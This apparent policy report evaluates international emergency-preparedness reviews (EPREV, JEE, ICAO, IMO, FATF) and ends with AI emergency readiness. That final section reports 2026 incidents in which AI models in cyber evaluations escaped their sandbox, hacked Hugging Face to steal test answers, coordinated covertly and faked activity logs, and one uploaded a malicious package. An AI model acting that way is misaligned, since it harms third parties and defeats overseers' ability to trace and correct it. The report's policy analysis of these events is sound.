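Nine of the eleven concern preparation, staffing, deadlines or satisfaction. The IAEA hands out its host questionnaire at the exit meeting, so officials rate how well the mission helped their country improve before the country has had time to improve. The reviewers rate the interviews, the teamwork and one another on a five-point scale, with the top three points counted as positive.

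The last two indicators come closer to measuring results. However, the figure for implementation relies on the host's own report and its entries in EPRIMS, and the IAEA can count repeated findings only if the country hosts another mission. That count would have included at least one finding in Hungary, where both teams called for doctors to learn the symptoms of radiation exposure. But none of the eleven indicators measures how quickly an alarm reaches a county, or whether a hospital could cope with the patients.

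The 75% target is hard to interpret because a high figure could mean that the host examined its own arrangements honestly and thoroughly, or that the reviewers relied on the self-assessment and found little else. If a team makes 12 recommendations and the host already knew about nine of the problems, the mission meets the target, but the other three could be trivial or the most important in the report.

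The overlap between the self-assessment and the team's recommendations also can't show how much both sides missed. Suppose Varland, the invented country, lists 20 gaps in its self-assessment, and the team makes 12 recommendations, nine of them about gaps on the list. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same formula gives 20 × 12 ÷ 9, or about 27 gaps, roughly four more than the 23 the two sides found between them. But the formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that all gaps are equally easy to find. Reviewers read the self-assessment before they arrive, which tends to increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. Some faults also appear only when people work under pressure, and questionnaires and interviews are unlikely to find those.

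An outside evaluator could learn more by comparing old EPREV reports with what later went wrong in exercises and incidents, but no such evaluation seems to be public. The IAEA doesn't appear to publish its missions' results on the eleven indicators either, although the 90% estimate for Slovenia's action plan appears to be measured against the 100% target.

Much of the material for an evaluation should already exist. GSR Part 7 requires countries to judge their exercises against objectives set in advance, to show that people can recognise an emergency, raise the alarm and respond effectively. An evaluator would have to collect those judgments and compare them with the reviewers' findings.

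### Barakah before the attack

Few countries that hosted an EPREV have later had a serious event at a nuclear power plant, but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has. In March 2015, an EPREV team reviewed the arrangements for an emergency at the Barakah plant, which was still under construction.

When the IAEA team visited the United Arab Emirates, much of what it came to see did not exist yet. The main emergency centres were still under construction, the two reception centres for evacuees had not been designed, and few procedures were ready. The IAEA's *Peer Review of the Arrangements in the United Arab Emirates* (2015) called the designs impressive but left it to the follow-up mission to judge whether they were adequate.

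The plans already had problems, though. The plant's strategies for protecting people did not fully match those of the authorities outside it. If an accident happened while the first reactor was running and the others were unfinished, about 17,000 workers would have to leave the site, but the off-site plan didn't mention them. The nuclear regulator, FANR, was supposed to fill at least eight posts in the off-site emergency organisation but had not worked out how to staff them for a long emergency.

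The EPREV team was more lenient than its host on one point. An earlier IAEA mission had recommended that the UAE establish a basic capability to treat radiation injuries. FANR considered the recommendation still open, but the team closed it because a hospital near the plant had an interim capability and was setting up a permanent one.

The 2015 report also dealt with the loss of electrical power, which became the main problem eleven years later. A reactor needs power for cooling even after it shuts down. The operator's analysis showed that most of the risk of core damage came from station blackouts, in which a plant loses both its outside supply and its emergency generators. The reviewers commended the operator for including this finding in its emergency plan, and wrote that it reinforced the need for a response that could withstand power failures. They were right to treat power loss as a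 priority, but the operator had already identified it as one.

David Nodwell brought a team of seven back to the UAE in September 2019. They visited the plant, its emergency facilities and a hospital in Ruwais. According to the IAEA (2019), they found that the UAE had dealt with most of the recommendations, and they praised how often its organisations held drills and changed their plans afterwards. But the government's strategy for protecting the public, the subject of the first recommendation in 2015, was still a draft. The plant's first reactor entered commercial operation in April 2021.

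### The drone strike and the review that followed

On 17 May 2026 three drones entered the UAE from the west. Its forces intercepted two, and the third started a fire in an electrical generator outside the plant's inner perimeter. Unit 3 lost its outside power supply, and emergency diesel generators took over. Arab News' *IAEA says it is offering technical support to UAE* (2026) reported IAEA chief Rafael Grossi as saying the Emirati authorities reacted very quickly by shutting down a reactor. Nobody was injured, and radiation levels stayed normal.

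Grossi visited the plant on 2 June and spoke to the shift that had been on duty. Gulf News' *Barakah incident underscores need to shield peaceful nuclear sites under global law* (2026) reports that he called the attack a "trial by fire" that the staff had passed "with flying colours", and said it showed the value of training and drills. UAE officials gave some of the credit to a large international exercise that the country had hosted in 2021. Three days after his visit, Grossi told the IAEA's board that the strike had been a "serious compromise of nuclear safety", according to Gulf Times' *UAE nuclear plant attack 'serious compromise of nuclear safety'* (2026). Both descriptions can be true, because a good response doesn't make the attack less dangerous.

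The EPREV missions can't take much credit for the good response. The plant's safety systems start automatically when outside power fails, and they would have done so if no foreign reviewer had ever visited. The shift crew's actions on the site are also mostly outside the scope of an EPREV. The strike tested very little of what the reviewers had actually criticised or praised:

| What the reviewers examined in 2015 or 2019 | Did the strike test it? |
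|---|---|
| Ability to respond when power fails | Partly: unit 3 lost outside power, but its diesel generators worked |
| Matching strategies for protecting people on and off the site | No: there was no release to protect them from |
| Evacuation of the construction workforce | No: all four reactors were in operation by then |
| Treatment of contaminated patients | No: there were none |
| Staffing for a long emergency | Hardly: the plant needed the generators only briefly |
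| Guidelines for ending a nuclear emergency | No: Grossi said there was never a radiological emergency |

One function within EPREV's scope did get a real test, because the UAE had to tell other countries what was happening. Grossi praised the UAE for sending the IAEA accurate and timely updates.

A direct hit would have tested much more of the UAE's emergency preparedness. According to the United Nations, the Security Council heard after the strike that a direct hit could cause a substantial release of radioactivity, which might require evacuation, sheltering and food restrictions. The events of 17 May don't show how well the UAE would have carried out those measures.

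The UAE then invited the IAEA to look at what had happened. A team of six spent eight days there in October 2026. They visited the damaged areas and the main emergency facilities, and met senior staff from the plant and FANR. They studied the plant's response, the national emergency arrangements and the lessons the UAE had drawn. This went beyond an EPREV, which excludes the response to real events.

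World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026) reported that the team acknowledged the quick return of outside power, effective oversight by the regulator, and the training of operating staff. The team recommended stronger emergency arrangements, more reliable and resilient infrastructure, and better coordination between those responsible for safety and those responsible for security. The advice on coordination seems the most specific to a drone attack, since the guards and the reactor crew would have to respond to the same event at once. The advice to strengthen emergency arrangements could apply to any country, and the public account doesn't mention which arrangements were weak.

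A review after an event has an advantage over an ordinary EPREV because reviewers can ask what people did instead of what they would do. They can also check logs and alarm times and compare people's accounts. But this team was not very independent. Its leader, Amgad Shokr, heads the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, which runs EPREV and had exchanged information with the UAE during the event. The IAEA's head had announced the result four months earlier and had credited training the agency helped provide. The team may well have been right that the response was effective, but a failing verdict would have been awkward for both the IAEA and the UAE.

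Even an entirely independent review could not have shown what the earlier missions contributed, because nobody can observe how the same attack on Barakah would have gone without them.

### Japan before Fukushima

Japan had an IAEA review less than four years before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, but it was an early IRRS mission to the nuclear regulator, not an EPREV. The 2007 team found Japan's legal framework for nuclear safety comprehensive. It advised the government to clarify the regulator's role in relation to a separate safety commission, and encouraged more systematic work on accidents worse than those the plants were designed for. The latter advice was relevant, but the main conclusions did not cover whether local authorities could manage an evacuation. During the accident, officials had to abandon the local emergency centre, about five kilometres from the plant, partly because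 it had no filters to keep out radioactive material. The interior ministry had pointed out the lack of filters in 2009, but the regulator had not fixed it. A full EPREV might have found the same fault by visiting the building, but Japan already knew about it and would still have had to fix it. Japan still hosts regulatory reviews. Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026) records the latest, in January and February 2026.

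### What exercises add

Exercises come closer to a real emergency than a review does. The IAEA holds its largest exercise, ConvEx-3, every three to five years to test the two conventions on early notification and assistance. The 2021 exercise is the one UAE officials credited after the drone strike. Romania hosted the next one on 24 and 25 June 2025, simulating a severe accident at its Cernavodă nuclear power plant.

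More than 75 countries and 10 international organisations took part in the 36-hour exercise. They had to exchange information, make decisions in real time, inform the public and coordinate medical help and other protective measures. Romania's neighbours Bulgaria and Moldova worked on matching their measures across the borders, so that people living a few kilometres apart wouldn't get conflicting instructions about whether to stay indoors. The organisers added physical security problems and cyberattacks to the scenario, and used a social media simulator to test how officials dealt with the public. Teams from seven countries also practised measuring radiation from the air and on the ground, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025).

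Each participant could test its own part. The NEA, the nuclear energy agency of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, practised surveying and reporting the decisions of governments outside the accident country. Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI (2025), said the main aim was to let countries test their readiness for an accident abroad that might affect them.

Like any exercise, ConvEx-3 lets observers time actions that an EPREV team usually only reads about. Because it lasts 36 hours, they can also watch people work overnight and hand over to a new shift, when information often gets lost.

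ConvEx-3 was still easier in some ways than a real accident would be. The IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Emergency Preparedness*, which invited countries to register, gave the dates in advance, so participants could make sure their best people were available. Five of the seven countries that sent radiation-measuring teams in 2025 (Bulgaria, France, Lithuania, Moldova and the United States) had also sent teams to an earlier, smaller IAEA exercise that simulated a release at the same plant, Cernavodă. Repetition is good training, but we learn less from it about how the teams would manage in an unfamiliar country.

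It is much easier to find out who took part in the exercise than what went wrong. On the day it ended, Carlos Torres Vidal, then head of the IAEA's emergency centre, said it had demonstrated the strength of international cooperation. The agency's statement mentions no failures. The agency promised to collect feedback over the following weeks and produce a final report before a conference in Riyadh that December, and the NEA also said that it was helping to identify gaps. No detailed list of failures seems to be public. There must have been some, since it would be remarkable for every message to arrive on time in an exercise with 75 countries.

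Exercises therefore have a similar publication problem to reviews, and perhaps a worse one, since the IAEA now publishes full EPREV reports unless the host objects. Both would be more useful if their results were compared. If reviewers found that Varland's alarm procedure met the standard, and the next exercise showed that the alarm took three hours to reach the county, the IAEA would learn about its reviews as well as about Varland. It would need the host's permission to keep and compare the results.

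### What COVID-19 showed about health reviews

Public health offers a much larger test. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) in 2016 to assess whether countries can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks and other health emergencies. It works much like an EPREV: a government volunteers, rates its own arrangements, and then receives a team of foreign experts for about a week. But a JEE also produces scores. The first edition had 48 indicators in 19 areas, such as laboratory testing and disease surveillance, and each received a score from 1 to 5:

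1. No capacity
2. Limited capacity
3. Developed capacity
4. Demonstrated capacity
5. Sustainable capacity

More than 100 countries had hosted a JEE by the time COVID-19 spread around the world, which made it possible to compare their scores with how they did in the pandemic. The United States, for instance, received mostly high scores in 2016 and later had more than a million COVID-19 deaths.

One country doesn't prove much, but the wider pattern was not encouraging either. Haider, Yavlinsky, Chang and colleagues (2020) found that neither JEE scores nor the Global Health Security Index correlated with countries' COVID-19 detection response time or mortality. The index is a separate ranking of 195 countries, based on public information instead of visits. Countries' scores on the two measures had a correlation of 0.82.

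Countries with better JEE scores tended to have more COVID-19 deaths per million, not fewer. The correlation was only 0.37, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation between countries. The scores were also of little use for predicting how soon a country detected its first case, which depended much more on how likely travellers were to bring the virus from China.

Age explains a good part of the wrong direction. COVID-19 killed far more old people than young ones, and countries with high scores tend to be rich and have older populations. Suppose that the disease kills 5% of infected people aged 65 or over and 0.1% of everyone else, and compare two invented countries:

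| | Well prepared, older | Poorly prepared, younger |
|---|---|---|
| Population aged 65 or over | 20% | 4% |
| Share of each age group infected | 15% | 20% |
| Deaths per million people | 1,620 | 592 |
| Deaths recorded if the younger country misses half | 1,620 | 296 |

The prepared country prevented a quarter of the infections the other one had, but it had almost three times as many deaths, and more than five times as many in the official figures. A simple comparison would make its preparations look harmful. Undercounting is a realistic problem, because a country with poor laboratories will fail to recognise some deaths and will also get a low JEE score for those laboratories.

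When Haider and colleagues adjusted for the share of older people, higher JEE scores were no longer associated with higher death rates, but no clear benefit appeared either. Each additional point on a 100-point version of the score went with a death rate about 1% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% lower to 2% higher. Over ten points, that range would run from about 34% lower to 22% higher. The data, which ended on 1 July 2020, were therefore compatible with a large benefit as well as with some harm, so the study didn't find that preparedness was useless.

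A larger study, *Pandemic Preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), covered a longer period and tried to correct for more of these problems. It estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries and territories up to the end of September 2021. It found no meaningful association between measures of preparedness, including the JEE, and either the infection rate or the share of infected people who died. Differences in age accounted for about 47% of the variation in that share, and about 44% remained unexplained.

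Trust was more closely related to infections. The collaborators calculated that if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, there might have been about 13% fewer infections worldwide. The same calculation for trust in other people gave about 40% fewer. These estimates hold only if trust caused the difference, which a comparison between countries can't establish. But people who trust the authorities and one another are plausibly more willing to isolate or get vaccinated, and a JEE team does not score trust.

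One of the main replies from defenders of these measures is that the death figures were still not good enough. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a Predictor of COVID-19 Excess Mortality Standardised for Under-Reporting and Age Structure* (Ledesma, Isaac, Dowell and colleagues, 2023) used estimates of all deaths above the normal level and adjusted them for age. Countries with higher scores on the index then had lower mortality (coefficient −0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08). The result did not hold with estimates from the WHO and *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Some of the researchers had helped to create the index, and they tested it rather than the JEE. Their work is a good reason not to treat the earlier studies as final, but it doesn't establish that reviews predict performance.

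The other reply is that the JEE measures whether a country has the laboratories, staff and plans that international health rules call for, and was never meant to predict deaths. A government can have all of these and still ignore its scientists, and no review of laboratories would detect that in advance. This is fair, and the countries with high scores might have done even worse without their preparations. But then a high score doesn't show whether a country will cope, which is what most people would want to know.

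The health results don't apply directly to EPREV. A pandemic lasts for years, and its death toll depends on age, travel, vaccines and how people behave every day. The most urgent part of a reactor accident may last a few days and affect one region, so the outcome could depend more on preparations such as a working alarm and enough evacuation buses. EPREV findings might therefore predict performance better than JEE scores did.

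Nobody can yet check whether EPREV reviews predict how a country will perform in an emergency. EPREV gives no scores, and the 2015 report on the UAE warns readers not to compare countries by their number of findings. The warning is sensible, but without scores or comparable counts, researchers have no measure to test. The WHO published JEE scores, so researchers could compare them with COVID-19 outcomes and show that they predicted those outcomes poorly.

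## How other international reviews put pressure on states

A country hosting an EPREV review can narrow the scope, keep the report private and skip the follow-up. Governments have less freedom under four other review schemes. European Union (EU) law requires member states to accept reviews of nuclear safety. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), both United Nations agencies, audit how governments supervise airlines and ships. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, evaluates how countries fight money laundering and publicly lists some that do badly.

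### Nuclear safety in the European Union

The EU amended its nuclear safety directive in 2014, after Fukushima, and made peer review a legal duty in three situations:

- At least every ten years, a member state must assess its own regulator and legal framework and invite foreign experts to review the relevant parts.
- At least every six years, member states must assess their nuclear installations on one shared technical topic and let the others review the result.
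- After an accident that could require protective measures off the site, the state must invite an international review without undue delay.

A member state cannot lawfully refuse, and the European Commission can take a state to court for failing to carry out a directive. Euratom's *On the implementation of the obligations under the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which covers 2019 to 2022, records seven infringement procedures over this directive that the Commission had closed. These concerned gaps in national legislation, not failures to fix problems that reviewers had found.

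The duties also leave out most of what an EPREV covers. An IRRS mission satisfies the first duty, and the topical reviews cover installations. A member state can therefore meet all its regular obligations without a foreign reviewer checking whether its police and hospitals could handle an evacuation. The next topical review is unlikely to change this, because the regulators' association WENRA (2026) is developing three possible topics for it: operating experience, climate change and natural hazards, and instability in the electricity grid.

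The latest topical review was about fire. Eighteen member states had to take part, and Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom volunteered. Each regulator published a national assessment, and experts from other countries sent written questions about it. The *2nd Topical Peer Review Summary Report* (2025) by ENSREG, the group of European regulators that runs the reviews, counts 2,691 questions and comments, including 130 from outside stakeholders such as campaign groups. The experts then discussed their conclusions with the countries at two workshops. They visited a few research reactors but otherwise worked from documents.

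The reviewers listed 56 areas for improvement and found no critical deficiencies. The countries had already identified 43 of these themselves, or 77%, which is close to the 75% the IAEA aims for in an EPREV. Some of the 13 they had not identified were significant. In Hungary, for example, the reviewers found that the backup diesel generators at the Budapest Research Reactor were so close together that one fire could disable them all.

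Countries still had some control over the scope. Regulators chose the 122 installations to report on, and the review's board could only recommend additions. *Topical Peer Review II on Fire Protection* (Becker, 2025), a critique commissioned by a network of campaign groups, found that Hungary had ignored the board's advice to include the waste storage at its Paks plant. Hungary also declined to answer a question about failures of fire protection equipment, calling it out of scope, although other regulators answered it. Evidently, a legal duty does not ensure that a government will be open. But ENSREG publishes the national reports, the questions, the answers and a review of each country, so anyone can see which questions a government avoided, whereas an EPREV report leaves such questions out.

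A poor result leads to a national action plan and progress reports, but no fine or ranking. Only some countries act on their weaknesses. According to Becker, Hungary's regulator has ordered a university training reactor to submit its missing fire risk assessment by a deadline. Poland has no plans to give its Maria research reactor a fire brigade, although its regulator and the reviewers both listed the lack of one as a weakness.

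It is too early to know how many of the 56 improvements will happen. The United Kingdom published its action plan only in September 2026, according to Fire Safety Matters' *ONR confirms robust sector fire safety standards* (2026). The topical reviews are modelled on the "stress tests" that European regulators carried out after Fukushima. About ten years after those tests, nine member states had completed their action plans, and five others had 13 actions still open between them. This was slow, but regulators kept publishing updates until most of the work was done. The public can't tell how much of the work most EPREV hosts have finished.

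### Aviation

ICAO sets safety standards for international flights, but governments have to license the pilots, certify the airlines and inspect the aircraft. In 1995 some states complained that ICAO had no way of knowing whether all governments did so. It started a voluntary assessment programme, funded by donations, and gave the results only to the state concerned. ICAO carried out 67 assessments within two years, according to its *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*, while EPREV took 20 years to reach 48.

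The assessments confirmed that poor supervision was a problem worldwide. In 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities recommended a compulsory programme, and ICAO's Assembly approved one in October 1998. Warwick, an aviation journalist, reported that about 85 states had requested a voluntary assessment by then. For many governments, the change therefore only required others to accept assessments as they already had. ICAO would also pay for the audits from its regular budget and apply the same criteria to everyone.

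The United States had been assessing foreign aviation authorities since 1992 and restricting airlines from countries that failed. Some states probably preferred a common international audit to a series of national ones, which gave them another reason to agree. States still worried that rivals would use a bad result to keep their airlines out of a market. FlightGlobal reported that the Assembly agreed to limit the audits to safety purposes so that no one could exploit them for commercial gain.

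ICAO's compulsory audits began in January 1999. Each state had to sign a standard agreement that it could not change, whereas an EPREV host can negotiate its terms of reference. By January 2025, ICAO had carried out audits or related checks in 187 countries, 97% of its members.

ICAO auditors work through a standard set of questions in eight areas, such as airworthiness and accident investigation. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which its arrangements are satisfactory, according to the law firm Deneys. The state has 45 days to comment on the draft report and then submits a corrective action plan. ICAO decides whether the plan is acceptable and later checks evidence that the state has carried it out. The IAEA, by contrast, receives an EPREV action plan only for information.

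States accepted publicity in stages:

| Year | Who could see the results |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Only the assessed state |
| 1999 | The audited state, with a summary for all other members |
| 2004 | All members, with a summary for the public |
| 2007 | All members would also learn at once of any unresolved "significant safety concern" |
| 2010 | The Assembly told ICAO to find a way of making these concerns public |

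Anyone can now compare countries' audit scores on the website of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). If ICAO had asked for public scores in 1998, states might not have agreed to compulsory audits.

A significant safety concern is more serious than a low score. ICAO raises one when a state lets an airline or other holder keep an authorisation without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international flights. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other governments can refuse to let it fly to their countries. In 2015, after auditors found that Thailand had not properly checked the airlines it certified, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand created a new aviation authority and put its international airlines through certification again. ICAO lifted the concern in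 2017.

Scores have also risen without a crisis. African Pilot (2026) reported that Nigeria's overall score rose from 70% to 91% after a check in April 2026. The global average was 69% in 2025, according to Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. The weakest areas were resolving known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections, none of which a government can fix just by passing a law.

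It is harder to show that the audits prevent crashes. Flying has become safer since 1999, but aircraft and pilot training have also improved. Rich countries tend to have both higher scores and newer aircraft, so simply comparing scores with accident rates would be misleading, as similar comparisons were for health reviews and COVID-19.

The programme also has trouble finding enough people. ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025) lists 114 active auditors and warns that experienced staff are retiring while the budget is frozen. ICAO now chooses which countries to audit partly by risk instead of auditing each one on a fixed cycle, so some published scores can be many years old.

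### Shipping

The IMO's audits examine how a government carries out its duties under the main shipping treaties. Auditors check, for example, whether the government has put the treaties into national law, surveys the ships that fly its flag and investigates accidents. They do not rate individual ships. The audits were voluntary from 2006 and became compulsory on 1 January 2016.

States amended existing treaties, including the main conventions on safety at sea and pollution from ships, rather than negotiating a new one that each government could have ignored. This helped a great deal because such amendments normally take effect on a set date unless enough governments object. A reluctant state therefore had to organise opposition to avoid an audit, whereas it can avoid an EPREV by not requesting one.

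Many states also had little to lose from compulsory audits, because they already had reasons to be audited. A 2009 EU directive required member states to request an IMO audit at least once every seven years. From 2011, the port authorities of Europe and Canada, which coordinate their inspections, classed a ship as low-risk only if its flag state had undergone an audit. Low-risk ships could go two to three years between routine inspections, while ordinary ones were inspected about once a year. Since shipowners can choose where to register, a country that earned money from its register had a commercial reason to volunteer. After ten years of voluntary audits, governments also knew what to expect, and they had seen from aviation that a compulsory scheme could work.

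The consequences of an IMO audit were mild enough for states to accept. The IMO gives no public scores and has no equivalent of a significant safety concern. An audited state must write a corrective action plan and can expect a follow-up. Other governments receive a summary, but the full report stays confidential unless the state agrees to release it. The IMO also circulates general lessons without naming countries.

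This secrecy makes the scheme's effect very hard to judge. Port authorities publish how often they detain ships from each flag state, which would be a reasonable measure of results. If the IMO also published audit scores, researchers could test whether countries that improved their scores later had fewer ships detained. Without the scores, outsiders can see that nearly all maritime states have accepted audits, but they can't tell whether the audits make ships safer.

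### Money laundering

More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the FATF's standards, either as members or through one of its regional partner bodies. They agree to evaluations by experts from other countries. A government could still refuse to take part or block publication of the report, but either is a reason for the FATF to consider listing the country.

Evaluators give one set of ratings for technical compliance, meaning whether a country has the laws and institutions that the FATF's 40 recommendations call for. They give another for effectiveness, meaning whether the system achieves 11 outcomes in practice. A law that requires companies to register their real owners would count towards technical compliance. To rate effectiveness, evaluators would ask how often the police had found an owner who was hiding. They look at investigations, convictions and confiscated assets,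 and interview banks as well as officials. The country has to demonstrate that its system works, so a lack of evidence counts against it.

The two ratings can differ widely. In a 2022 stocktake, the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36% ten years earlier. But 97% of the 120 countries it had assessed were rated low or moderate at preventing money laundering. A review that rated only the rules would have made these countries look far better prepared than they were.

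EPREV does not separate plans from performance. For example, Varland, the invented country from earlier, might have a good plan for giving people iodine tablets but a poor record of delivering them in exercises. An EPREV team could mention both in a finding, but a reader who saw only the number of findings would not know which needed work.

A country with poor enough results normally gets a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF can put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The country agrees to an action plan, and a team visits to confirm the changes before the FATF takes it off the list. The most serious cases go on a separate "black list". Myanmar joined Iran and North Korea on it in October 2022.

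The FATF cannot impose fines. Listing hurts a country mainly through banks, which may ask more questions about payments to it or stop handling them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. That is a very large effect, although listed countries often have other problems that also put investors off. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing. Both results suggest that listing puts pressure on governments, but they don't show that it reduces money laundering, which is hard to measure because criminals hide it.

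Powerful countries have less to fear. In 2016 the United States received the lowest effectiveness rating for preventing the misuse of companies, but its overall results were good enough to keep it off the list.

### Do states just learn to satisfy the assessors?

The more a bad result hurts a government, the more reason it has to prepare for the assessment instead of the danger. The FATF's figures are consistent with this concern, since countries improved their rules much more than their results. ICAO makes its questions available in advance, and governments use them to rate themselves. Nigeria's score for aerodromes rose from 57.5% in 2023 to 95% in 2026, but the score alone can't show whether the country made its airports much safer or became better at documenting what it did.

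Preparing for the assessors can also do harm. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law it presented as a response to FATF criticism. One provision let the interior minister suspend civil society officials who faced terrorism charges. Human rights organisations called the law a pretext for controlling critics. The FATF still put Turkey on the grey list in 2021, and that year it also began to study the unintended consequences of its own standards.

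But a state sometimes has to fix a problem to satisfy an assessor. A government that hires 20 aircraft inspectors only to pass an audit still has 20 more inspectors. The objection is strongest when the easiest way to pass is to write a document, and much weaker when the state has to produce something useful in itself. Measuring results helps, though governments can manipulate those too. For example, a police force can raise its number of convictions by prosecuting small, easy cases. ICAO plans to consider questions about outcomes, while trying to keep its audits consistent between countries.

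Pressure may also make officials less candid, which was one of the arguments made in 2011 against compulsory IAEA reviews. The aviation audits are compulsory and still find many faults, but they don't show how many more they would find if officials had nothing to fear.

### What depends on the field

Several features of these schemes would work in almost any field. An agency could use a standard agreement, publish its questions and the answers, rate a state's rules and performance separately, and reject a weak action plan. It would need governments' consent, but no special power over them.

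The strongest pressure is harder to copy, because it comes from people outside the review who control something the country needs.

| What a bad result can lead to | Who decides | Why they can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on a country's airlines | Other governments | Airlines need permission to fly to other countries |
| More frequent ship inspections | Foreign port authorities | Ships have to call at foreign ports |
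| Slower, costlier or refused payments | Foreign banks | Most international payments pass through banks in a few financial centres |
| Legal action for breaking EU law | The European Commission and the EU's court | Member states have accepted their authority |

States outside the EU face no equivalent pressure over nuclear emergency preparedness, and even EU law does not require a full review of it. A country with poor evacuation plans can keep running its reactors and selling the electricity. Its neighbours can refuse entry to an unsafe aircraft, but they cannot stop fallout at the border.

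## What reviewers of AI emergency readiness would have to work with

An EPREV team has an agreed standard and can ask to see a national emergency plan. In December 2026, a team reviewing a country's readiness for an AI emergency would have no such standard, and few governments could show it a plan for one. The team could examine incident-reporting laws, cybersecurity plans, general emergency powers and a growing amount of material about a few AI companies.

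### What an AI emergency might be

Definitions of an AI emergency differ mainly in how much harm they require. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as one on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. That threshold is consistent with the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and with "catastrophic risk" in SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models. An article in The Strategist, an Australian policy publication, uses a much lower threshold and defines a crisis as any threat to public safety or national security that involves one of the most advanced models.

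The IAEA's definition of a nuclear emergency may be a better model than either, because it includes perceived hazards as well as real ones. A rumour that AI agents had got into a bank's payment system could cause a run on the bank even if it was false.

The best-documented AI incident so far happened in July 2026 and killed nobody. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards turned down. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine that was online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for a California State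 Assembly hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible. If Hugging Face had been unable to stop the attack, a government might not have known whose computers to shut down.

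The agents also made the incident harder to reconstruct. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that the agents had left messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Investigators can usually trust a power plant's alarm records after an accident, but after an AI incident they may first have to check whether the records are genuine.

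OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems. The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. The test machines had internet access that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about, and the models' instructions said they had none. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, and the two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

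This required, on a smaller scale, much of what a state would need to do in a national emergency, such as noticing the problem, tracing its source and warning the victims. Companies did most of that work themselves.

### Emergency plans and exercises

Among the large powers, China names AI most explicitly in its emergency planning. Its general national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI safety alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. A Chinese standards committee has also issued guidance for companies on responding to security incidents in generative AI services. But China does not seem to have published a detailed plan for how ministries and provinces would handle an AI emergency together.

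The United States has no federal plan for what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, according to The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to existing federal instructions for cyber incidents. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) considered the Action Plan ambitious but found that it did not specify how agencies would carry it out or under what authority.

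Neither the European Union (EU) nor the United Kingdom appears to have a plan specifically for AI emergencies. The EU has a plan for large cyber crises, updated in 2025, which it could use if AI agents attacked several countries at once. The UK government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a continuing problem rather than a sudden event. British officials would probably respond to an AI incident under their plans for cyberattacks or for failures of power and communications.

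General plans aren't necessarily a weakness. If AI agents disabled a water company's computers, engineers would need to restore the water supply whatever the cause, and a good cyber plan would already list whom to call. But a general plan can miss problems specific to AI. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to investigate the attack. If a government had to shut down the model its responders relied on, they would lose their main tool during the emergency.

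Exercises could reveal such problems, but few seem to have been about AI. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran the first federal AI exercise with industry in June 2024, a four-hour session with about 50 people. After a second exercise that September, the agency published a voluntary guide to sharing information about AI security incidents. This work was a useful start, but it came before agents could do what OpenAI's did in 2026. The Future Society also works with US and European officials to test how well existing laws would work in a crisis. No comparable national exercise on AI seems to be public in China, the EU or the United Kingdom. A review team could still learn from their cyber exercises, especially if the host shared the evaluations.

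### Duties to report incidents

Reporting laws are the most specific official texts that a review team could study. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), New York and Illinois define such incidents identically.

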